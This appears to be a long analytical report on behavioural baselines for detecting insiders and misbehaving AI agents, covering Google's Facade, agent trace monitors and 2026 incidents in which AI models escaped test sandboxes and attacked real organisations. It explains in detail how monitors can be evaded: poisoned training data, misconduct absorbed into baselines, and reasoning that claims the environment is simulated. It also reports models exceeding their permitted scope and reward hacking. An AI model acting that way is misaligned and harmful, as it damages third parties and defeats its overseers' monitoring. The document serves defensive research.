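Facade is a peer baseline, but this is hard to see in the example with two employees, where Bob supplies half the data. Suppose instead that the company has 100 payroll accountants and 100 chip engineers, who make 500 accesses each. Since his first day, half of Bob's accesses have been to chip designs he has no reason to read. Everyone else opens only files for their own work.

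A baseline built from Bob's own history would show no change, because he has always opened chip designs. With the simplifying assumption that Facade gives all accountants the same context, 250 of the company's 100,000 events are accountants opening chip designs. The lift for an accountant opening a chip design is about 0.01, compared with about 2 for an engineer, so Bob's accesses would stand out.

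If all 100 accountants behaved like Bob, the lift would rise to 0.67, half the 1.33 that an engineer would then have. Like other peer baselines, Facade therefore works less well as dishonesty spreads among people in the same role.

Bob's past accesses can still affect his score, because Facade describes a resource by its users. If he opens one design repeatedly, his name becomes part of its description, and his later accesses look less unusual. *Facade* acknowledges this effect but notes that the first access still scores highly. The detector would therefore get a new chance to catch a thief each time he opened a new design, but a thief who returned to the same document every day would soon be harder to notice.

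### Fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees to act as insiders for two weeks under supervision. Most were software engineers, and all knew how the company stored information. Each looked for secrets about one of four subjects outside their normal work: a media-sharing platform, a future hardware product, AI research or security research. They chose their own methods and could work together, but they used only the access they already had and took nothing out of the company.

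Investigators used the volunteers' reports to identify 980 attack events in the logs. Of these, 686 were requests to internal sites and services, 258 were document accesses and 36 were accesses to database tables. The background was the real activity of the company's more than 100,000 full-time employees, plus its contractors and temporary workers.

The highest-ranked attack event was in the top 0.0003% of events. The logs contained at least 100 million events over two weeks, so hundreds could have ranked above it. Reviewing the highest-ranked 1 in 100,000 events would have found four attack events, all from the search for hardware secrets. Reviewing the top 1 in 10,000 would have found almost 10% of the attack events from the hardware search and at least one event from two of the other three searches, but analysts would have had to read thousands of events a day.

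Google therefore ranks people instead, after two further steps. The first removes a high-scoring access if someone with similar coworkers used a similar resource at about the same time, since the two people probably shared a business reason. This assumes an attacker is unlikely to control several colleagues at once.

Next, Facade groups each person's accesses from the past seven days into clusters of similar ones and adds up the highest score from each cluster. Twenty documents from one secret project might add only one score to the total, while documents from several unrelated projects would add several. An insider cannot lower this total by doing more harmless work. But if someone spaces thefts weeks apart, each weekly total includes at most one of them.

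With ten people audited a day, this method found 3 to 4 of the 15 volunteers, depending on the training run. Simpler ways of combining the scores, such as taking each person's average or highest score, needed far more audits to do as well.

Ten audits a day for two weeks is 140 audits. If people were chosen at random, those audits would find about 0.02 volunteers on average, out of 15, so Facade did more than 100 times better than chance. But only 2% to 3% of its audits would have reached a volunteer, and the result holds only if an analyst recognizes every attacker who comes up for audit. The test also favored Facade, because the volunteers were told to act outside their normal work, and Facade measures departures from normal work.

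### Few false alarms and many misses

Google reports a false positive rate below 0.01% for this test. The rate is that low because the audit budget was ten people, which is less than 0.01% of a workforce of more than 100,000. It would stay that low no matter how many attackers the auditors missed, and in this test they missed 11 or 12 of the 15.

A very low false positive rate usually comes with a low detection rate because the scores of harmful and harmless events overlap. Many attack events were ordinary acts, such as looking up a possible victim in the staff directory. A threshold low enough to flag these lookups would also flag a vast number of innocent ones. When analysts can review only 1 event in 100,000, the threshold has to be so high that it misses 976 of the 980 attack events.

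Google accepts that Facade may detect only a tiny share of malicious events, because once an analyst notices a single theft, an investigation can uncover the rest. Facade can therefore still catch a useful share of attackers.

Facade also has more chances to catch an insider who keeps stealing. If it had an independent one-in-four chance of catching such an insider every two weeks, it would find about 90% of them within 16 weeks. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because someone whose thefts look plausible for their role this week will probably look just as plausible next week, and may never rank high enough for an audit.

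### Copying the attacks into the training data

The engineers tested in two ways how much misconduct Facade's training data can contain before detection fails.

The engineers first added random errors by labeling mismatched pairs as natural. As long as these pairs made up less than 1% of the natural set, Facade could still find some attack events at an audit rate of 1 in 100,000. Performance fell as their share rose. The engineers consider 1% unrealistically high, since it would mean the logs attributed one event in 100 to a random person.

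In the second experiment, the engineers copied the volunteers' attack events into the training data and labeled them as natural. The table gives the results. The copies' share of the roughly 10 billion training events is based on the assumption that the engineers copied all 980 attack events.

| Copies of each event | Share of training events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | up to 0.00004% | Found some attack events at 1 audit in 100,000 |
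| Up to 16 | up to 0.00016% | Found some attack events at 1 audit in 10,000 |
| 256 or more | 0.0025% or more | Worse than choosing events at random |

Facade tolerated random errors in almost 1% of the natural set but failed when copied attacks made up only 0.0025%. Random errors are spread over the whole company, so few of them fall on any one combination of person and resource. The copied attacks all reinforced the exact combinations that Facade later had to find.

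Lift may explain why many copies could make detection worse than chance. Suppose ten team members each open a design 100 times a year, and every employee makes 1 in 100,000 of the company's accesses. If the networks treated each person's context separately, each team member would have a lift of about 10,000 for the design. An outsider who opened it once would have a lift of about 100, which is high compared with a random pair but far below the team's. With 16 accesses, the outsider's lift would be about 1,600. With 256, it would be about 20,000 and each team member's would fall to about 8,000, so the outsider's accesses would look more normal than the team's.

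The training data covered one year, so 256 copies correspond to about one access every working day, 16 to one every three weeks, and four to one a quarter. Even a peer baseline may therefore miss constant misconduct if the same person repeats the same acts often enough, but the presence of rare thefts in the training data doesn't necessarily prevent detection.

The experiment does not establish how many real thefts Facade could tolerate in its training data, because the engineers trained the networks on copies of the test events, labeled as harmless. Real thieves vary what they open and when, so their old thefts would resemble new ones less closely and might hide them less well. But a real thief's repeated visits would also enter the resource's list of users, which copying finished events presumably does not change. That would make real misconduct harder to detect than the copies suggest.

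The volunteers were also existing employees who played the role of insider for two weeks. None was a new hire who had been stealing since their first day. Facade's design should allow it to score such a person, but the test did not measure how well it does so.

### What Facade cannot judge

According to *Facade*, the system's main limitation is that it cannot detect malicious acts that look the same as everyday work, such as an employee stealing a file that their job requires them to read. Google relies on other defenses against such theft. A system like Facade would probably have given low scores to Ana Montes's reading about Cuba, which was part of her job. It would probably have had a better chance of flagging Robert Hanssen, who in 1999 read about a mole hunt that was not part of his job.

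Facade scores the act of opening a file, which gives it an advantage when the information then leaves without a trace. Opening a document usually creates an entry in a company's logs, but photographing the screen does not. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, described such a case in February 2026 in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Google's internal security systems detected an engineer's activity in 2023, and the company revoked her access. Prosecutors allege that she and her husband then photographed hundreds of screens, but do not say which system detected her. The charges remain allegations.

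An insider who knows how Facade works could try to influence its inputs by scheduling meetings with a target team or reviewing the team's code. This would make the team's files look more relevant to the insider's work. The engineers argue that colleagues would notice the unusual contact. They also expect that attempts to evade Facade could trigger one of Google's rule-based detectors.

Alerts can also be hard to interpret. In an earlier version of the paper, the engineers noted that security analysts often know little about the work of the person they are auditing. They might look at a real attack and fail to recognize it, which the test assumed would never happen.

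Facade does not currently work on AI agents because it relies on meetings, code reviews and the management hierarchy to describe a person, and agents generally lack these. The engineers believe that training on mismatched pairs could be adapted to agents, but they consider it an open question what to use in place of coworkers.

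## Baseline detectors built for AI agents

Detectors designed for AI agents use traces, the step-by-step records of the tools an agent called during a task, and do not need the data on coworkers that Facade relies on. Several of them score well in tests. But most of the tests involve a well-behaved agent that an outsider has tricked, so the detector could learn what was normal from honest work.

### What an agent's log can contain

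Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logging. They distinguish five kinds of information:

- the context of a run, such as which agents took part and what state they were in
- the inputs and results of each step, including the arguments of a tool call and the data that came back
- measurements such as time, cost and the amount of text processed
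- any reasoning that the agent writes out, such as a plan
- the permissions under which it acted

Developers can build logging into the agent's own software, or a company can record traffic at a gateway that all tool calls pass through. Recording at the gateway reveals less about the agent's reasoning but needs no access to the agent's internals. The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but a misaligned agent could leave out its real aim.

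The simplest profiles use counts. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for logging agents' actions and comparing them with a baseline. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing, and expired in October. Each log entry records the agent, the time, the tool, its arguments and the outcome. It also carries a digital signature and a code computed from the previous entry, so deleting an entry leaves a detectable gap. The profile includes events per minute, the variety of tools, the cost per task and how concentrated payments are among recipients.

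In Sharif's example, a shopping agent normally produces 8 events a minute and makes payments of around $40. An attacker's hidden instruction makes it attempt repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient, at 30 events a minute, so almost every feature departs from the agent's profile.

### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

Counts don't capture the order of an agent's actions or whether one action makes sense after another. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses a gateway log to learn both. One of the paper's test agents reads a patient's symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches each department's checklist.

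TraceAegis first works out the order in which the agent calls its tools. In normal runs, the agent calls two tools to interpret the symptoms, A1 and then A2, before it calls any department's tool. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopedics (B) and psychiatry (M), and the agent may call their tools in either order. TraceAegis therefore puts A1 on the first level, A2 on the second and all the department tools on the third, where order does not matter.

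It then cuts each run into short units with one branch each, so that a new combination of familiar departments does not look abnormal. For example, the run A1→A2→B→M becomes A1→A2→B and A1→A2→M.

Next, a language model turns the units into rules. If knee pain led to orthopedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the combined rule allows either symptom to lead to orthopedics.

TraceAegis checks each new run in two steps. It first flags a run containing a unit that never occurred in the normal runs, for example because the agent called B before A1. If the order is familiar, TraceAegis then checks the conditions in the rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this second check.

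### How well TraceAegis did

Liu and colleagues tested the triage agent and a second agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with details that did not fit together.

The published scores imply that each test used about 300 normal runs, which presumably left 1,000 for learning. On that basis, the table gives approximate results for the five language models that Liu and colleagues tried inside TraceAegis.

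| Language model | Triage: detection rate | Triage: false positive rate | Purchasing: detection rate | Purchasing: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The learned profile clearly improved detection. Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 detected only 78% of abnormal triage runs and 76% of abnormal purchasing runs. But a false positive rate of 3% means 30 false alerts for every 1,000 normal runs.

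Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's working agent, which searches software for vulnerabilities. The company's own testers planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. One attack made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94%.

In all these tests, the abnormal behavior starts outside the agent. Liu and colleagues list two sources, the user's instructions and tool responses, and some of the faulty responses are accidental. They do not consider an agent with bad goals of its own, and they build the profile from runs they already know to be normal.

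TraceAegis would be especially vulnerable if that assumption were wrong, because new runs can add relationships to its profile but never remove any. Suppose the triage agent ends each run by sending the patient's details to an outside address, using a tool it is allowed to use. The sequence enters the profile with the first run, and later runs with similar symptoms pass both checks. TraceAegis could treat even a single theft during learning as normal indefinitely, whereas a baseline built on averages would give it less weight as honest runs accumulated.

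### Rimal's thirteen experiments

In 2026, Rimal of Coventry University tested whether detectors made for human insiders also work on agents. Rimal converted employee logs and agent traces into the same features and ran thirteen experiments with three kinds of detector. One was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a record as abnormal if a few splits separate it from the rest. After training on 329,000 user-days of employee logs, it kept 97% of its detection power on agent traces.

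The 97% figure appears to compare the transferred detector with one trained on the agent data itself. It is not the share of misconduct the detector caught, because the same measure came to 104.8% on another set of agent benchmarks, and a detection rate can't exceed 100%.

A detector can also keep nearly all of its power and still be weak. *The Metric That Misleads* (Rimal, 2026) tested an isolation forest on the simulated employees in version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, who are probably also the source of the 329,000 user-days. The isolation forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.799, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught only 4.4% of the attack days, slightly fewer than random selection would. A neural network that examined a week of activity at a time caught 14.9%.

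Rimal's results for tool misuse seem contradictory. The category comes from a list of agent risks by OWASP, a security nonprofit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of agent failures, applies the label when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but stays within its privileges. On synthetic data, Rimal's detectors had a ROC-AUC of about 0.52 for tool misuse, barely better than guessing. On 500 trajectories (records of complete runs) from a benchmark called ATBench, they scored between 0.81 and 0.94.

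Rimal attributes the low score to "circular synthetic methodology". The circularity probably arises because anyone who generates artificial misuse has to decide which features it will change. If they give misuse the same tool counts and timings as permitted work, reasoning that the agent stays within its privileges, the detector has no difference to find, and the score of 0.52 would only reflect that assumption.

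The higher scores are better evidence, but they do not come from agents working in a company. ATBench's trajectories are also generated, although human reviewers checked them. If its unsafe runs are longer than the safe ones or use different tools, a detector could score well from that difference alone.

OWASP's categories cover both hijacked agents and agents that misbehave on their own, so the scores do not measure detection of misalignment separately. Because the transferred detector learned from employees' behavior, the experiment could not show what happens when the baseline comes from a misaligned agent.

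### Tests of other agent detectors

High scores on one benchmark may be weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations, including the one for TraceAegis. In the mixed test sets, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, far more than a company would expect to see.

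Abbasi and colleagues also trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. Their ROC-AUC fell to 0.47–0.52, no better than chance. The detectors had probably learned quirks of the data. In AgentDojo, for example, five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. Some features were easy to manipulate. On AgentDrift, adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text cut the detection rate of one detector from 77% to 3%.

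Both benchmarks consist of outside attacks, in which text returned by a tool redirects an agent that was doing what the user asked. The trained detectors learned from runs labeled as attacked or not, so none had to build a baseline from an agent with bad goals.

*TrajAD* (2026) detects the agent's own faults, such as endless loops and redundant steps. But these are mistakes in carrying out a task, and an agent can make them while pursuing the goal it was given. The detector also learned from examples labeled as normal or faulty.

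*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) covers a case closer to misalignment from the start. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model or its software and that a particular input triggers. The agent has the fault when it arrives, although an attacker put it there. A backdoored agent usually behaves well until the trigger appears, so it is more like an agent that waits to misbehave than one that steals every day. These detectors, too, appear to have learned from labeled examples, which a company with a newly deployed agent does not have.

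### Commercial monitoring and the AEBA draft

Security companies already sell baselines for agents. According to *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a July 2026 white paper from Exabeam, most of the company's baselines take about 14 days to form, and the rules that depend on them raise no alerts in that time. Any misconduct during this period, which Exabeam describes as calibration, becomes part of the baseline. Other rules, such as those that detect attempts to get around a platform's safety controls, work immediately. Agents that exist for only a few hours or days never acquire a baseline.

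In one of Exabeam's scenarios, "Rogue Digital Worker", a malicious employee reconfigures an agent that had been handling support tickets properly. Despite the name, the attack comes from outside the agent, and the product can compare the agent's new behavior with its earlier, proper behavior.

Sharif's draft partly addresses slow drift. It requires both a 24-hour baseline and a 90-day one, and treats a growing gap between them as a warning, so a drifting agent would find it harder to hide than it would with the single updating average in the Kerviel example. Sharif recommends secret and partly random thresholds to counter agents that know about the baseline. He concedes that the method cannot detect constant misconduct, which the draft describes as "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious", and leaves it to checks before deployment.

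### When an agent's peers are copies of it

The draft also recommends comparing each agent with its peers, because a single agent cannot corrupt that reference. But if the peers are copies of the same model, they share its faults.

Suppose a company has 100 agents that each process 200 expense claims a day. An honest agent approves about one claim a day without a receipt, because a few claims are exempt. Agents that run on model A are too lenient and approve six such claims a day. If all 100 agents run on model A, the peer average is six, and an agent that approves six has a z-score of zero.

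The result is very different if the baseline comes from honest agents on a different model, B, which average one approval. If the approvals occur independently, the standard deviation is also about one, so six approvals give a z-score of 5, above Denning's threshold of 4.

The mix of models also matters. If 90 agents run model A and 10 run model B, the peer average is 5.5, so the honest agents look unusual.

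Copies can still be useful peers when only one misbehaves. If an attacker hijacks one of 100 copies, the other 99 show what it would normally have done. The same applies if all 100 would steal payroll data but only one has access to it. A peer baseline made of copies fails when they all share a tendency to misbehave and all have the chance to act on it.

### Why updates force a baseline to be relearned

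A company can replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools overnight. Any of these can change its normal conduct.

Suppose the customer-service agent handles 60 queries a day and reads two files for each. It averages 120 reads a day, with a standard deviation of 10. After an update, it reads three files per query, or 180 a day, which is a z-score of 6. The security team gets an alert every day until it starts a new baseline. The alerts then stop, whether the agent uses the third file to give better answers or to steal data.

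Relearning the baseline after an update therefore solves the problem of false alarms, but if the new model is misaligned, the new baseline includes its misconduct from the first day. The honest behavior recorded in the log came from the old model.

Relearning also takes time. With a 14-day learning window and a new model every 30 days, rules that need a mature baseline are inactive 47% of the time. If updates come every two weeks, those rules never start working.

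The AEBA draft requires a signed log entry for every deployment change, so that an unexplained shift in behavior raises an alert. This would help expose tampering, but if an authorized update introduces the misalignment, the signed entry gives the reviewer an innocent explanation for the shift.

Detectors can become much less accurate when the model changes. The backdoor study used 1,198 traces from six language models. Detectors trained on one model were 92.7% accurate on that model but only 49.2% accurate on the others, mainly because the models differed in their timing. A version that accounted for which model was running was 90.6% accurate.

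New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from one detector, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. When they also hid some of the names during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Training this way can make a detector more tolerant of updates, but it doesn't show whether the new behavior is acceptable.

### The case for monitoring agents

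Defenders of behavioral monitoring can argue that agents should be more predictable than people because their jobs are narrower. The triage agent in the TraceAegis test, for example, called fewer than five tools in an average normal run, almost always in a fixed pattern.

*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioral security software. About 72% of respondents thought their organizations were better equipped to spot odd activity by non-human identities than by human staff. Non-human identities include any software that logs in to a system, such as a scheduled backup, so this figure is not specific to AI agents.

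Respondents were less confident about AI agents. Nearly half said their organizations were not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. These are self-assessments, and the vendor benefits from interest in the subject, but the split is plausible. Unlike a backup program, which repeats the same steps, an agent chooses its own, and Exabeam notes that two runs of one workflow can produce completely different sequences of actions. The argument from regularity is therefore strongest for agents with a narrow task and few tools.

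A narrow task also makes it easier to write down what the agent should do. Checking the agent against a fixed written standard does not require that the agent's past behavior was honest. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared a language model given written criteria with a statistical baseline on 75 login scenarios, none involving AI agents. The language model missed 11.8% of the anomalies, while the baseline missed 74.5%. The test favored the language model, which apparently received the same severity scale that the researchers used to label the scenarios.

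A monitor can also judge an agent's actions against the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves that request. It needs no learning window, so it could in principle catch an agent that was misaligned from the start. On AgentDojo it had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, far above the detectors trained on the other benchmark. However, the agents in this test had been hijacked, so it doesn't show whether AlignmentCheck would catch one misaligned from the start. And if 2% of runs were attacks, only 10% of its alerts would be correct with one language model and 32% with another.

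*BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that compares the tools an agent planned to use with the tools it used. This can reveal a sudden departure from the plan. But the agent writes the plan, so a misaligned agent could include the harmful step in it, much as Kerviel supplied the explanations for his own trades.

A company could also give the same work to a different model and compare the results. In the expense example, it could take one day's claims from ten of the agents on model A and rerun them on model B. Each agent approves five claims a day that it should have rejected, so the comparison would produce about 50 disagreements for a person to examine. Constant misconduct is easy to find this way because almost any day's work contains it. The method fails if model B has the same fault, which is a reason to choose a model from another developer.

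## A model trained with a hidden goal, and the 2026 break-ins during security tests

Researchers can study how to find a model's faults by planting one themselves. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find the objective. In 2026 it trained a version of one of its commercial models to cheat and compared it with the ordinary version. The same year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta attacked real organizations during security tests, in a series of break-ins caused by faults that nobody had planted.

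### What a planted fault looks like to a baseline

Researchers who plant a goal in a model know what an audit should find, so they can tell whether the audit succeeded. They also know that the goal was there before anyone used the model. A baseline built from the model's own history would therefore include no honest period, as with Montes.

In an alignment assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 it trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means earning the training reward in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers gave the variant a hacking exercise with no honest solution, where it could get the answer only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The variant did so in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other commercial models never did.

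A monitor trained on the variant's first hundred runs would have a baseline of about 38 attacks per hundred, so it would not flag a similar number in the next hundred. A reviewer who compared the variant with the ordinary Opus 4.8 would expect no attacks, and would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one within ten runs (1 − 0.62^10).

The comparison works this well because the researchers chose an exercise that brought out the fault. During routine office work, the two versions might have behaved alike. The researchers also had an unaltered version to compare with. If ordinary training goes wrong, there is no such version, and the next best reference is a different model.

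### Which model to compare with

Anthropic ran two more simulations on its commercial models. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. The other consisted of programming and data tasks that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
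|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise, with a z-score of about 6 against the other seven models, which average 26% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In the sandbox test, the others average 36% but vary so much that Mythos 5's z-score is only about 1. A peer baseline would have classed it as normal in that test, although it tried to break out in more than half of its runs. Anthropic warns that the exact rates depend on how its automated tester behaves. All eight models also come from one developer, so they may share faults that don't show up in the table.

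Anthropic had already met this problem while building Mythos 5. It trained two versions, one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation between earlier training runs. Employees also found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The baseline described the earlier runs accurately, but those runs varied too much for it to reveal the regression.

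### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Developers use capture-the-flag exercises to test how well their models can hack. The model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which a model attacked real systems instead, all during exercises built by the testing company Irregular. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

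- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to crack its practice target, then found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
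- An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after it came across the company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

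Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the three incidents the company then knew about as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models' written reasoning had described the targets as part of the exercise, and Anthropic took this at face value. By September it had changed its mind, and its new assessment faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

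### Who noticed, and after how long

Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a more serious incident of its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of a sealed test environment in July and broke into the real Hugging Face while looking for answers to a hacking test.

| Incident | Started | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
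|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Internet access on July 8, break-in from July 11 | Hugging Face's security team, on its own systems | Public disclosure on July 16, five days after the break-in began |
| The same incident, as seen by OpenAI | As above | A security alert on July 19 about unusual identity-related requests | 11 days after internet access |
| Models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Test began July 25 | AISI's security team, which saw unusual data transfers on July 28 | 3 days |
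| Three Anthropic incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts on July 24 | Up to about three months |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, in a further review in August | About seven months |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Irregular, which notified developers in late July | About two months |

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet against the rules and using an unauthorized message board that agents had improvised in a shared software service. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Both the alert and the responders' explanation were correct. Agents using the message board then overloaded the service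 and caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face found the intrusion independently. Its staff had already stopped the activity and begun reconstructing it when OpenAI made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action against real people and organizations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes and links to the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts and no known harm. According to OpenAI (2026), two of the 19 involved an OpenAI model, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it.

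Irregular also told OpenAI on July 29 that a model had exploited a real website because the fictional target had the same domain name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported the same kind of coincidence for Google, which confirmed its incidents in September. Gemini stopped once it had evidence that the companies were real. Meta had confirmed on August 5 that one of its models hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July.

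The victims did not reliably detect the break-ins either. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations described in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only when it reviewed the transcript.

### When attacking systems is normal

A behavioral baseline depends on harmful actions looking different from normal work, and in a hacking test most of that difference disappears. An accountant's agent that starts guessing passwords is easy to spot. In a capture-the-flag exercise, guessing passwords is the assigned work, and it is harmful only if the system's owner has not agreed to it.

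In its most aggressive run, Opus 4.7 attacked its practice target for about 1,800 actions, then found the real company and spent much of the remaining 260 or so actions on it. If a monitor had learned the kinds of action in the first 1,800 (scans, login attempts, database queries), the attack on the company would have looked normal. A monitor that recorded each action's destination would have registered a change at about action 1,816.

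Even that feature would have failed for Mythos 5 if the monitor had to learn what was normal from the same run. The model reached the real internet at action 30, so about 70 actions in a 100-action learning window would have come after that point. The monitor could therefore have learned to treat outside destinations as normal well before the model published its package, around action 1,400.

Comparing a run with other runs also has a weakness here. Four runs of the same exercise attacked the same company, so each would have made the others look ordinary, as copies of one model would. Mythos 5 behaved more distinctively, spending hundreds of actions trying to register email accounts, find a phone number and get money to pay for one. Few exercises require any of this, so a peer baseline that counted such attempts would probably have flagged the run long before the upload.

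Anthropic tested the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking and found that they would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main transcripts, including many from before the model reached the internet. They would have blocked the break-ins but also the legitimate exercise, so Anthropic switches them off for these tests.

A different safeguard checks each action Claude proposes while working as a programming agent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the safeguard is instructed to allow.

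### Outside addresses and a written rule

The most obvious difference between a practice target and a real one is where the traffic goes. Anthropic used this difference in its widest search, which covered about 481 million transcripts from security tests, training and other work. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

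An outside address is therefore a weak anomaly signal in general, because millions of harmless transcripts contain one, but it is much stronger in a test that is supposed to be sealed. The testers had already decided that the model should have no internet access, so they could have written a rule to stop the run at any connection beyond the listed practice machines. For Mythos 5, this rule would have applied at action 30, more than 1,300 actions before the upload, without anyone having to judge whether the model was misaligned. Even an alert on a harmless connection would have been useful, because it would have exposed the misconfiguration.

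A learned norm could have worked as well as the rule only if the earlier runs had been sealed off from the internet, because then the usual number of outside connections would be zero and the first one would stand out. But the January incident and the research model's later one used the same opening, so the internet had been reachable for months. A norm learned from those months could have included outside connections, even though the first one would have been a breach under the rule.

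Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. OpenAI's incident shows how such a rule could fail if it is carelessly written. Its agents were allowed to contact an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used that service to fetch pages from the internet. A monitor at the edge of the sandbox would have recorded permitted traffic to an internal address, so the rule also has to cover the connections that the service makes.

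It also has to identify machines by address instead of by name, since several of the fictional companies shared a name with a real one. It cannot work unchanged in a test like AISI's, which needs the internet. Testers would have to list the sites from which agents may download tools, or forbid particular acts such as opening accounts. AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI caught the activity through the volume of data leaving its systems, and unusual requests alerted OpenAI on July 19. Behavioral baselines track features of this kind, but both alerts came after the agents had acted outside the test.

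Written limits can change how a model behaves as well as help a monitor. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% after a notice that access was not permitted, and in none after an explicit instruction from the operator. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction can therefore lose its effect within a few steps, which is a reason to enforce the limit outside the model.

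### Explanations that misled a monitor

Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This can help when the actions alone are ambiguous, but the model's account may be wrong. Anthropic ran such a monitor over the three main transcripts, with and without the reasoning.

| Run | With the written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% |
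| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | Caught the incident | Flagged nothing |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this, just as control staff at Société Générale mistakenly accepted Kerviel's explanations. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the research model only after that model had written that it was harming a real company. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either version raises an alert, would have caught both incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

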